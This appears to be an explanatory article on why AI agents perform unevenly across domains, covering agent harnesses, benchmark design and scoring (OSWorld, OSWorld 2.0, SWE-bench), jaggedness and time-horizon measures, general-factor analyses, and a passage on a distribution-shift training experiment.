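# Uneven performance of AI agents across domains, and why combined abilities are hard to evaluate

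## What an AI agent is and how its work is scored

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal over many steps, each produced by a language model. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, and usually images, and produces text. The chatbots of 2023 used such a model to answer one question at a time. An agent can use the same model to search a website, edit a spreadsheet or run a program, then look at the result and continue. Companies began to deploy agents in larger numbers in late 2023, after OpenAI gave developers a standard way to connect its models to outside functions. Software development became the best-established use.

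Agents have improved quickly but unevenly. An agent that finishes a day's worth of programming may still mishandle an expense claim, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. How large the unevenness appears depends on what the agent consisted of and what the testers counted as success, neither of which is shown in a headline score.

### One task, step by step

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to reconcile forty supplier invoices with the company's ledger and email the discrepancies to the finance manager.

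The harness, an ordinary program around the model, runs first. It puts together the model's first observation, a text containing the accountant's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. One tool lists files, another opens a file, a third runs a short program and a fourth sends email. The model outputs a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here, the call names the file-listing tool and gives the location of the folder. The model cannot open the folder itself, so the harness reads the line, runs the tool and adds the result (forty file names) to the end of the text. It then passes the longer text back to the model, which produces the next call.

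Every later step has the same form. The agent opens an invoice, gets back its contents, opens the next, and looks up an entry in the ledger. After perhaps a hundred steps, the model produces the tool call that sends the email, and then a message to the accountant saying that the job is complete. The harness stops because this message contains no tool call. The message is model output like the rest, and nobody has checked the work yet.

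Researchers usually sort the abilities the agent needed into four kinds. Reasoning is drawing conclusions from the information at hand. Invoice 1187 is for 4,310 euros, but the ledger shows 4,130. A clerk may have swapped two digits, or the supplier may have issued a credit note for 180 euros, and the agent has to work out which explanation fits the other documents. Planning is choosing and ordering steps in advance, and changing the order when something unexpected turns up. The agent might copy all forty invoices into one table before comparing anything, or look them up one at a time, but it has to send the email last because sending can't be undone.

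Tool use covers picking the right tool, giving it correct inputs and interpreting what it returns. For example, if the file reader returns an empty page for a scanned invoice, the invoice may not be blank. Memory means keeping information from earlier steps and retrieving it when it matters. The model retains nothing between calls, so by the fortieth invoice, the only information it has about the first is what the harness passes back or what the agent can look up in its notes. When the text exceeds the length the model can take in, the harness has to shorten it and may cut the accountant's aside about ignoring differences under five euros.

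Even on a job this small, the four abilities are hard to evaluate separately. Suppose the email leaves out invoice 1187. The agent may have misread the scan, dismissed the difference as a credit note that does not exist, found the discrepancy at step 30 but lost it by step 90, or never scheduled a comparison for that supplier. All four faults produce the same email. The abilities can also substitute for one another. An agent that writes a short program to compare the two sets of figures needs much less memory than one that reads them in turn, and a model that writes out its reasoning can use those notes as memory later. A weakness in one ability may therefore have no effect under one plan but cause the job to fail under another.

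Real tests contain tasks very like this one. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced a set of long computer tasks under the same name, gives the example of an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial document, operate an old reimbursement portal, find the right amount among messy receipts and trace the order through email and bank records. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. The researchers found that agents handled clicking and coding well, but dropped constraints, missed information that arrived late, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped verification. The agents spent under 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. A dropped constraint might be a failure of memory or of planning, and the final result alone does not show which.

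### Model, harness and environment

An agent consists of a model, which is the trained network, and a harness, which is the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory and decides when to continue or stop. The environment is everything the agent acts on, which in the example is the folder, the ledger and the mail system. The boundary between agent and environment can blur, since an agent that saves its notes in the invoice folder is using the environment as memory. The distinction between model and agent matters because a score measures the whole agent, while headlines usually credit the model.

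The same model can score about ten points higher in one harness than in another on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected edition of OSWorld, an older and shorter test of general computer use. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the OSWorld team's official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in several harnesses with the same limit of 100 steps. It scored 66.0% in one and 76.3% in another. The lower score is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% when it worked only through the screen and 81.5% in a harness that also let it act by writing code.

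That second comparison changes the available tools as well as the software that manages them, and many published comparisons do the same. For example, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that can run text commands inside the OSWorld 2.0 machine, whereas the main official baselines typically rely on clicking and typing. An agent that can run commands could compare forty invoices with a few lines of code, while one limited to clicking and typing would have to scroll through them. Both results are legitimate, but the gap between them doesn't measure a difference between models.

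### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark turns jobs like the accountant's into a repeatable test. It needs a fixed set of tasks, an environment that starts in the same state every time, a checker that determines whether the agent completed each task, limits on how long and how often the agent may try, and a rule for combining the results, usually by averaging them. To make the invoice job into a benchmark task, a researcher would freeze the folder and the ledger, plant known discrepancies, replace the company's mail system with a private copy, and write a program that compares the email with the planted discrepancies.

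OSWorld has 369 tasks of this kind, which involve desktop and web applications and files. Computer science students solved about 72% of them, with a median time of roughly two minutes per task, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. OSWorld 2.0 has only 108 tasks, but the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Its environment includes 31 imitation web services, such as email, banking and team chat, and a simulated user who answers questions from a fixed set of information. The simulated user makes it possible to test whether an agent stops to ask questions.

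Checkers differ in what they examine. WebArena, which tests work on websites, uses a program to inspect the site's final state, including its databases, but not the steps the agent took. τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, also relies largely on the state of a database after the conversation. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes two other designs. In Agents' Last Exam, graders compare the agent's finished files with hidden reference answers; in WeaveBench, a judge also reads the screenshots, logs and record of actions. Checking the final state takes little effort and the result is hard to dispute, but it would pass an agent that reached the right list of discrepancies by luck.

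Checkers can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a checker that examines only the waypoints would also give credit for a driving route. A rigid checker may also reject a correct answer over harmless formatting differences. To limit such errors, OSWorld 2.0 had two people complete every task, ran several agents on each one, and kept judgments by language models to 11.53% of the total score. The original OSWorld needed extensive repair after release. XLANG Lab, which maintains it, had roughly ten people spend about two months working through more than 300 pieces of feedback before it launched OSWorld-Verified.

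The number of steps an agent is allowed also affects its score. In the results that Yutori copied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.9% of OSWorld-Verified with 15 steps per task, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. More steps do not always help. At the same three limits, its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, went from 31.2% to 43.9% and then fell to 41.4%. On most leaderboards, the agent gets a single attempt at each task, so the average does not show whether it would succeed at the same task again.

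Then there is the question of what to average. With strict or binary scoring a task counts only if everything in it is right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines the binary score on OSWorld 2.0 as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score instead gives credit for each task according to the share of checkpoints that pass. In symbols, if task *i* has *mᵢ* equally weighted checkpoints and the agent passes *cᵢ* of them, the partial score is the average of *cᵢ/mᵢ*, and the strict score is the fraction of tasks with *cᵢ = mᵢ*. (The actual benchmark gives some checkpoints more weight than others.)

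The partial and strict scores can differ widely. In June 2026 the best agent on OSWorld 2.0, built on Claude Opus 4.8 with a limit of 500 steps, had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%. Tasks there average about 27 checkpoints, so if each checkpoint had independently had a 54.8% chance of passing, almost no task would have passed in full. The failures must therefore have clustered, with the agent completing some workflows entirely and getting stuck early or often in others. An email that lists most of the discrepancies may be of some use to the accountant, but if she plans to pay suppliers based on it, the strict score is the relevant one.

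All of these are end-to-end tests, which score only the outcome of a whole task. A component test tries to measure one ability by itself. For the invoice job, a researcher might give the model two clean columns of figures and ask for the mismatches, so the model needs no tools and little planning. PlanBench tests planning by giving a model a written description of a puzzle, such as stacking blocks in a given order, and asking for a complete plan. Stanford HAI cites results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, which solved all 45 tasks in one family of puzzles. When researchers scrambled the descriptions to disguise the structure of the puzzles, it solved only 12 of 45 block-stacking tasks and 7 of 45 in Sokoban, a box-pushing game. Performance fell for most models in several families. Since the disguise doesn't change the underlying puzzle, the original scores partly reflected how readily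 the models could interpret the wording. Component tests therefore narrow the possible causes of a failure, but they don't completely isolate an ability.

### The record in 2026

On SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a body of code and a description of a real fault and has to produce a working repair. The AI Index reports that performance on this test rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. On OSWorld, which tests general computer use, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 66.3%, so agents still failed about one attempt in three. But the figure of close to 100% expresses the best SWE-bench result as a percentage of a human baseline. On the leaderboard in the same chapter, where every model ran in one shared harness, the top raw score in February 2026 was 76.8%, about ten points above the OSWorld score.

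Both numbers are now out of date. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled developers' own figures, which put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified. By August, the official OSWorld-Verified results had the same model at 86.0% and a specialised agent at 90.2%, well above the students' 72% on the original tasks. From these two tests alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that agents had nearly mastered ordinary computer work.

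OSWorld 2.0 makes that conclusion hard to defend. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only about a fifth of its tasks, despite having scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Scores here have also risen quickly since June. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run. In November, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that its successor scored 89% partial and 55% strict on a revised edition, OSWorld 2.1. The three strict scores cannot safely be treated as a single trend because the edition and grading changed, but even in the most recent result, nearly half of the tasks contained at least one failure.

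Top scores were similarly limited on other office tests from the same month. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, thezvi listed 7.2% for Fable 5.2 and 8.6% for Astra.

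Results on technical work are very different. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of original research-level mathematics problems. The best score at the end of 2025 had been 31.3%. The examples in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) include a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours.

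Percentages from different tests have no common scale, so the gap between 98% in mathematics and 8.6% in law might mean only that the legal tasks are harder or graded more strictly. The OSWorld 2.0 results are harder to explain this way, because people completed every task before it was added to the benchmark, typically in less than two hours. Agents that could work on mathematics and software for days still failed many of these tasks.

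## What it means for ability to be uneven, and how large the differences are

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of mismatch in 1988, observing that computers could outdo people at some demanding tasks but struggle with things almost anyone can do. He argued that this pattern, which became known as Moravec's paradox, arises because high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation, while perception takes a great deal.

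Language models can do well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with management consultants. AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar, and the researchers called the boundary between them a "jagged technological frontier". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the errors as local and opaque. A small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and users can't easily predict when.

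In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the same adjective for the systems themselves when he wrote of "jagged intelligence". According to The Indian Express, he contrasted AI systems with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together "from birth to adulthood". The newspaper also cites an example from Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka. He told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

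An anecdote like this shows that a weakness exists, but not how large it is. It also doesn't provide a standard of comparison for calling the system uneven, which is needed because people have strengths and weaknesses too.

### A profile measured against people

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the most explicit definition of uneven ability, which compares a model with a human population. It uses the average of a group because no single person is equally good at everything, but even a group has strengths and weaknesses. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the group counts as smooth. For example, a model isn't jagged just because it can't multiply two eight-digit numbers without writing anything down, since hardly anyone can.

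The first step is to choose a list of tasks. The list could cover cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which psychologists sort into ten to twenty categories. It could also cover practical skills, which are easier for users to interpret but far more numerous (one European database has about 14,000), or the jobs people actually give to AI. The second step is to choose a human comparison group for each task, usually typical adults or experts.

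The third step puts the results on a common scale. If a model scores *xᵢ* on task *i*, and the human group has mean *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ*, the model's z-score is *(xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ*, the number of human standard deviations by which it beats or trails the average. On some tasks a model may be hundreds of standard deviations ahead, and one such task would swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip each score at a limit *C*, for example 3:

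*z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))*

The list of clipped scores is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, *J*, is their standard deviation:

*J = √[(1/N) Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]*

where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄′* the average clipped score. *J* runs from 0 to *C*. A value of 0 means that the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task in the list.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

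| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, correct answers | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1, % solved | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 (z = −1.02) | 75 (z = 0.47) |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| *J* | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two z-scores. That is about 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests, but it improved far more on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been below the human average, so its profile is higher and smoother. Morris and colleagues offer these numbers to illustrate the method, and two tests are too few to establish how jagged either model was.

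### How the index behaves in hard cases

Changing the task list changes *J*, even if the model stays the same. If a tester added nine more mathematics tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on each, its *J* would fall from 1.50 to 0.87, although its score on visual puzzles would be unchanged. With mathematics tests alone, *J* would be zero. A list that mostly tests abilities developers train for will therefore make almost any model's performance look even.

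The choice of baseline matters as much, and the worked example already uses two different ones. Morris and colleagues treat AIME entrants as experts because people have to qualify for the contest, while the people who solved the puzzles represent the general population. Typical adults would do much worse than the entrants at contest mathematics. If they were the baseline and scored low enough for both models to reach the limit of 3, *J* would become 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

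Using a stronger group for the puzzles can even reverse the trend. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) lists a score of 98% on ARC-AGI for graduates in science and engineering, compared with 77% for online crowd workers. It gives no standard deviation for the graduates, but if it is five points, both Gemini models are more than three standard deviations below the mean, so both get −3. With the mathematics baseline unchanged, *J* is then 2.49 for the older model and 2.64 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is therefore more jagged, even though it solved 75% of the puzzles and the older one solved 41%.

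Either group can be the right baseline, depending on the decision. An accountant deciding whether to give an agent her invoices needs to know how it compares with a competent clerk. Someone judging whether a chatbot is safe for the public might care more about the average adult, because users will expect roughly that level of competence. So a value of *J* means little unless the baseline is reported with it.

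Clipping scores at 3 hides differences at the top of the scale. A system four standard deviations above the human average at office work and forty above it at mathematics would score 3 on both, so its *J* would be 0, the same as for a system of exactly average human ability at everything. Raising the limit would help only if the tests had room for higher scores, and often they don't. A perfect AIME result gives a z-score of 2.50 and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 result gives 1.57, so a system that got everything right on both would have a *J* of 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro was already within one question of a perfect AIME score. Some of the smoothing between the two models may come from a lack of harder questions.

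*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection to any such scale. A small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the other way round. Dividing by the human standard deviation gives the scale a familiar unit, but it can't make equal steps equally difficult or useful.

The comparison has a further gap for agents, because Morris and colleagues compare a model by itself with people who have no tools. They acknowledge that calculators, search engines and code could substantially alter the results on both sides. The field has not built up a large body of measurements since, and in May 2026 *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* still described the systematic study of jaggedness as at an early stage. The index is most informative for tracking one line of models over time, when the tasks and human groups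 stay fixed and few scores are near a ceiling. The profile is usually more useful than *J*, because a user needs to know where performance is low.

### Human time as a common scale

Another way to compare domains is by how long their tasks take people. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, does this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in skilled human working time, at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success.

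To estimate it, METR pays professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve. If *t* is the human time and *h* the horizon, the curve has the form

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))*

where *β* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks *β* averages roughly 0.6, which means that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

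The horizon is measured in the time people take to do the tasks, and an agent typically takes much less time on the ones it completes. The people timed are skilled but new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours for a new hire than for someone who knows the code. The curve also averages over tasks that can differ greatly. GPT-5's ability was uneven even among software tasks of similar length. Its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third and failed every time on another third.

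In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* extended the method from METR's own tasks to nine existing benchmarks for which it could find or estimate how long the tasks take humans. Many of these benchmarks published only an overall percentage for each model, so METR assumed a *β* of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce the published score.

Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and software were 50 to 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. For visual computer use, which METR measured with OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing at a similar rate, so computer use was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, at roughly 0.6 doublings a year.

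The computer-use figure was among the least certain, because METR had no results for individual tasks and had to assume how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. The cause of the gap was also unclear. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that poor tools were as much a problem as poor judgment. But time horizons were just as short on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of a page as text.

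In some domains the measure doesn't work. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below one half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. A question about a long film may depend on a few moments, so length adds little difficulty. METR left video out of its main comparison.

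### What happened to the computer-use gap

These results are out of date. Agents have since passed the human success rate on OSWorld-Verified, but its tasks are too short to show whether the gap has closed.

Applying METR's curve to two scores for Claude Opus 4.8 gives a rough estimate of the horizon for June 2026. The model's score of 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified implies a horizon of about 13 minutes, if a typical task takes two minutes and *β* is 0.6. Its strict score of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where tasks are 48 times longer, implies about 20 minutes. The two estimates are fairly close given that difference in task length.

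METR's 2025 comparison put the computer-use horizon at around two minutes in March of that year, so it had since grown perhaps seven- to tenfold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the software horizon had also been growing, doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, a software horizon of 100 minutes in March 2025 would have reached about 19 hours by June 2026, already beyond the 16 hours that METR thought its tasks could measure reliably (its November 2026 report uses harder ones). On these figures, the software horizon was still between 50 and 90 times longer than the computer-use horizon.

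This calculation depends heavily on the assumed slope, and the detailed results fit it only loosely. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20–24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. The curve for Opus 4.7 would predict closer to 40% on a half-hour task. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none of those shown completed a longer task. The paper also found that tasks people consider easy often remained hard for agents. Human time is therefore a poorer guide to difficulty here than in software.

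Progress after June was fast. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows that the best partial score had reached 77.9%, for Claude Fable 5.1, by early September. By the same arithmetic, Fable 5.2's strict score of 55% on OSWorld 2.1 in November implies a horizon of about two hours, six times the June estimate. If the revised tasks are as hard as the originals, the gap with software has begun to narrow, but confirming that would require running the same models on both editions and on software tasks.

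Agents can also be quick on the tasks they attempt. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in a simulation, well under half the median human time. Speed is separate from horizon, since an agent can fail a task much faster than a person would complete it.

### The case for one general ability

A good deal of statistical evidence seems to contradict the account so far, in which separate abilities rise at different rates. A model that beats another on a mathematics test usually beats it on coding and general reasoning too, so a single number predicts most rankings quite well.

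Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and coding drew on unrelated abilities, the median across categories should have been much lower.

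Principal component analysis is another way to show this. It finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second combination that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first combination captured about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024).

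Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. In its own analysis of 19 language models on five benchmarks, the figure was 90%. By this measure, models are more uniformly good or bad than people are, which is close to the opposite of Karpathy's contrast.

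Some of that agreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI warns that scores on different tests will tend to correlate when the models span a wide range of release dates, because a model from 2019 is bad at nearly everything and one from 2025 is good at nearly everything. A fairer comparison uses models from the same period. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four released from September 2024, when developers began to sell models trained to reason at length. The drop might mean that abilities are becoming less closely correlated, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models provide little evidence for this.

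Epoch AI's second component is small and of borderline statistical significance, but interpretable. High scores on tests of agents, such as OSWorld, raise a model's value on it, while high scores on tests of vision and advanced mathematics lower it. The component is called "Claudiness" because the models with the highest values were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

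### Profiles that do not depend on other models

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object to this kind of analysis because the factors are hard to interpret and depend on which models and tests are included. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that one earlier study of language models found three factors and another found only one.

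Their alternative is to rate the questions first, using 18 rubrics that each cover one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers then tested 15 models on those questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. To keep other demands from distorting this estimate, they counted a question only if its other demands were no higher than its level on that scale.

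Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can explain why the model fails. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its high third ability doesn't make up for that.

Very large models did best on the knowledge scales, while models trained to reason at length gained on logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, on social understanding. A single ranking can't represent these profiles, because a small reasoning model could be stronger than a larger conventional one on some scales and weaker on others.

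The profiles also helped to predict which questions a model would get right. The researchers measured how often the predictions ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Predictions from profiles of the questions' demands scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Average accuracy, the usual headline score, gets 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance of success.

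That last comparison is a fairly weak test, because even a single general ability score would beat an average if it were combined with a difficulty rating for each question. A language model trained on the text of the questions was a stronger baseline. It also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The profiles are therefore informative, though their advantage over other methods is modest until the tasks change. The battery contained few interactive tasks, so the result applies more directly to models than to agents.

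### How a common factor can coexist with a jagged profile

The two findings are compatible because correlations compare models with one another on each test, while jaggedness compares one model with people across tests. A made-up example with three models, scored in human standard deviations, shows that the correlations and the jaggedness can both be arbitrarily strong at the same time.

| | Mathematics | Software | Office work | *J* |
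|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.82 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.82 |
| Model C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |

The models rank in the same order on every test, the correlation between any two tests is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model is two standard deviations better at mathematics than at office work, so C has the same weakness as A even though C is better at everything.

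More generally, one can write the score of model *i* on test *j* as

*zᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ*

Here *gᵢ* is the model's general ability, and *bⱼ* is how much the test depends on it. The term *eᵢⱼ* is the part of the score specific to that model on that test, such as Claude's relative strength on agent tasks. The term *aⱼ* is how easy the test is for language models as a group compared with people. Because *aⱼ* is the same for every model, it disappears when a correlation subtracts each test's average. No analysis of models alone can recover it, however many benchmarks it includes. But if *aⱼ* is high for mathematics and low for office work, every model will have a jagged profile.

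A newer set of profiles fits this account. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimated 18 capabilities for six AI systems, using rubrics similar to those of Zhou and colleagues. The estimates varied more across capabilities than across model families. Switching developers would therefore change an organisation's exposure to a weakness less than switching tasks would.

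As expected, the shared term reappears when the data include people as test-takers. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* added nine human groups to a large table of model scores. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. A single ability scale can't place people above these models on the first test and below them on the second. A version of the index with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one.

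By late August 2026, the best models were above every human group on the scientific axis. On the abstract-puzzle axis they were probably above the average person but below experts, and on the agent-task axis they had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist. The fourth axis consists of old question-answering tests that nobody had run on recent models. The scientific result mostly reflects breadth of recall. On the hardest part of GPQA, the best model scored 94.6%, specialists with doctorates scored 81.2%, and highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, which is below chance.

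The placement of the human groups is uncertain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test had a score, and the agent axis was based on only a few human measurements. Four of the ten runs of the analysis put the groups in somewhat different positions, with the best models below the average person on puzzles. The need for more than one axis is much better supported than any particular ranking of models against people.

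None of this explains why models improve on so many tests together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability makes progress on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Both worlds would produce similar correlations between test scores, but only in the deep world would an agent's general score be a good guide to its performance on work that no developer has trained it for.

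Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration on several measures, but cautioned that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, because those are harder to train on.

A more direct test would check whether scores on an unusual task, absent from the training data, follow the general factor. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, is one attempt at such a task. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

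## Why skill learned in one environment may not carry to another

Researchers who train a small model know which tasks, tools and responses it has practised with, and they can change one thing at a time and measure how much skill the model loses. In one experiment, an agent kept almost all of its skill when its tasks changed from maps to medicine, but lost half of it when the same kind of tools had to be used in the opposite order.

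### What can be new about an environment

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it encounters later. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) define four kinds of shift, according to which part of the agent's work has changed. They call the overall problem OpenAgent.

A shift in the request changes only the wording. An accountant who usually writes "reconcile the invoices" might put the same instruction in a long, chatty email. The tools can shift too. A software update might rename the ledger search, change what it does, or make it require as input something it used to return. Feedback can also shift, for example if the file reader returns loose text instead of a table, or returns nothing at all. In a domain shift, all three change together, but the underlying structure of the work stays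 the same. For example, an agent that has learned to match invoices to a ledger might have to match a hospital's claims to an insurer's payments.

Any of these can do more harm to an agent than to a model that answers one question at a time, because an early misreading can affect every later step.

### The OpenAgent experiment

Lv and colleagues built a small artificial environment from public records of places in Beijing. They replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model could not answer from memory. The agent had 12 tools, three of which formed a loop. The first looked up a place's coordinates from its name, the second its phone number from its coordinates, and the third its name from its phone number. To find a phone number from a name, the agent had to call the first and then the second. The other tools returned a place's district or category, calculated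 distances, or looked up ticket prices. Tasks needed one to six steps.

The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 6,050 samples. One copy learned by imitation, meaning it was trained to reproduce worked solutions. The other learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. A correct answer earned 80% of the score, and correct formatting earned the rest. The researchers then tested both agents on 880 new tasks about a separate set of places. None of the changes in the tests had appeared in training.

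The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the drop from the familiar setting in brackets. Where the researchers altered three tools one at a time, it shows the average of the three results. Scores for the familiar setting are calculated from the researchers' published ratios.

| Change | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (familiar setting) | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
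| Request reworded | 20.9 | 78.3 (−4.0) | 74.8 (−16.6) |
| Request buried in irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 (−7.0) | 61.0 (−30.3) |
| Tool name replaced by a random code | 22.4 | 65.2 (−17.1) | 86.0 (−5.3) |
| Familiar tool name, changed meaning | 20.8 | 49.8 (−32.5) | 68.7 (−22.7) |
| Tool dependencies reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 (−42.6) | 43.6 (−47.7) |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 (−27.0) | 62.5 (−28.9) |
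| Tool returns an error | 22.2 | 55.3 (−27.0) | 67.7 (−23.6) |
| Error message names a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 (−24.9) | 89.1 (−2.2) |
| New domain, same structure | 26.8 | 59.2 (−23.1) | 87.8 (−3.5) |

Renaming a tool tests whether an agent has learned what the tool does or only what it is called. Replacing names with synonyms had a fairly small effect on scores. But when the researchers inserted a "1" into the name of the tool for adult ticket prices, the imitation-trained agent lost 15 points, even though the tool's description still explained its purpose. The other agent lost less than one point. The imitation-trained agent again lost far more when random codes such as "Tool_a2fb" replaced the names, leaving only the descriptions to show what the tools did.

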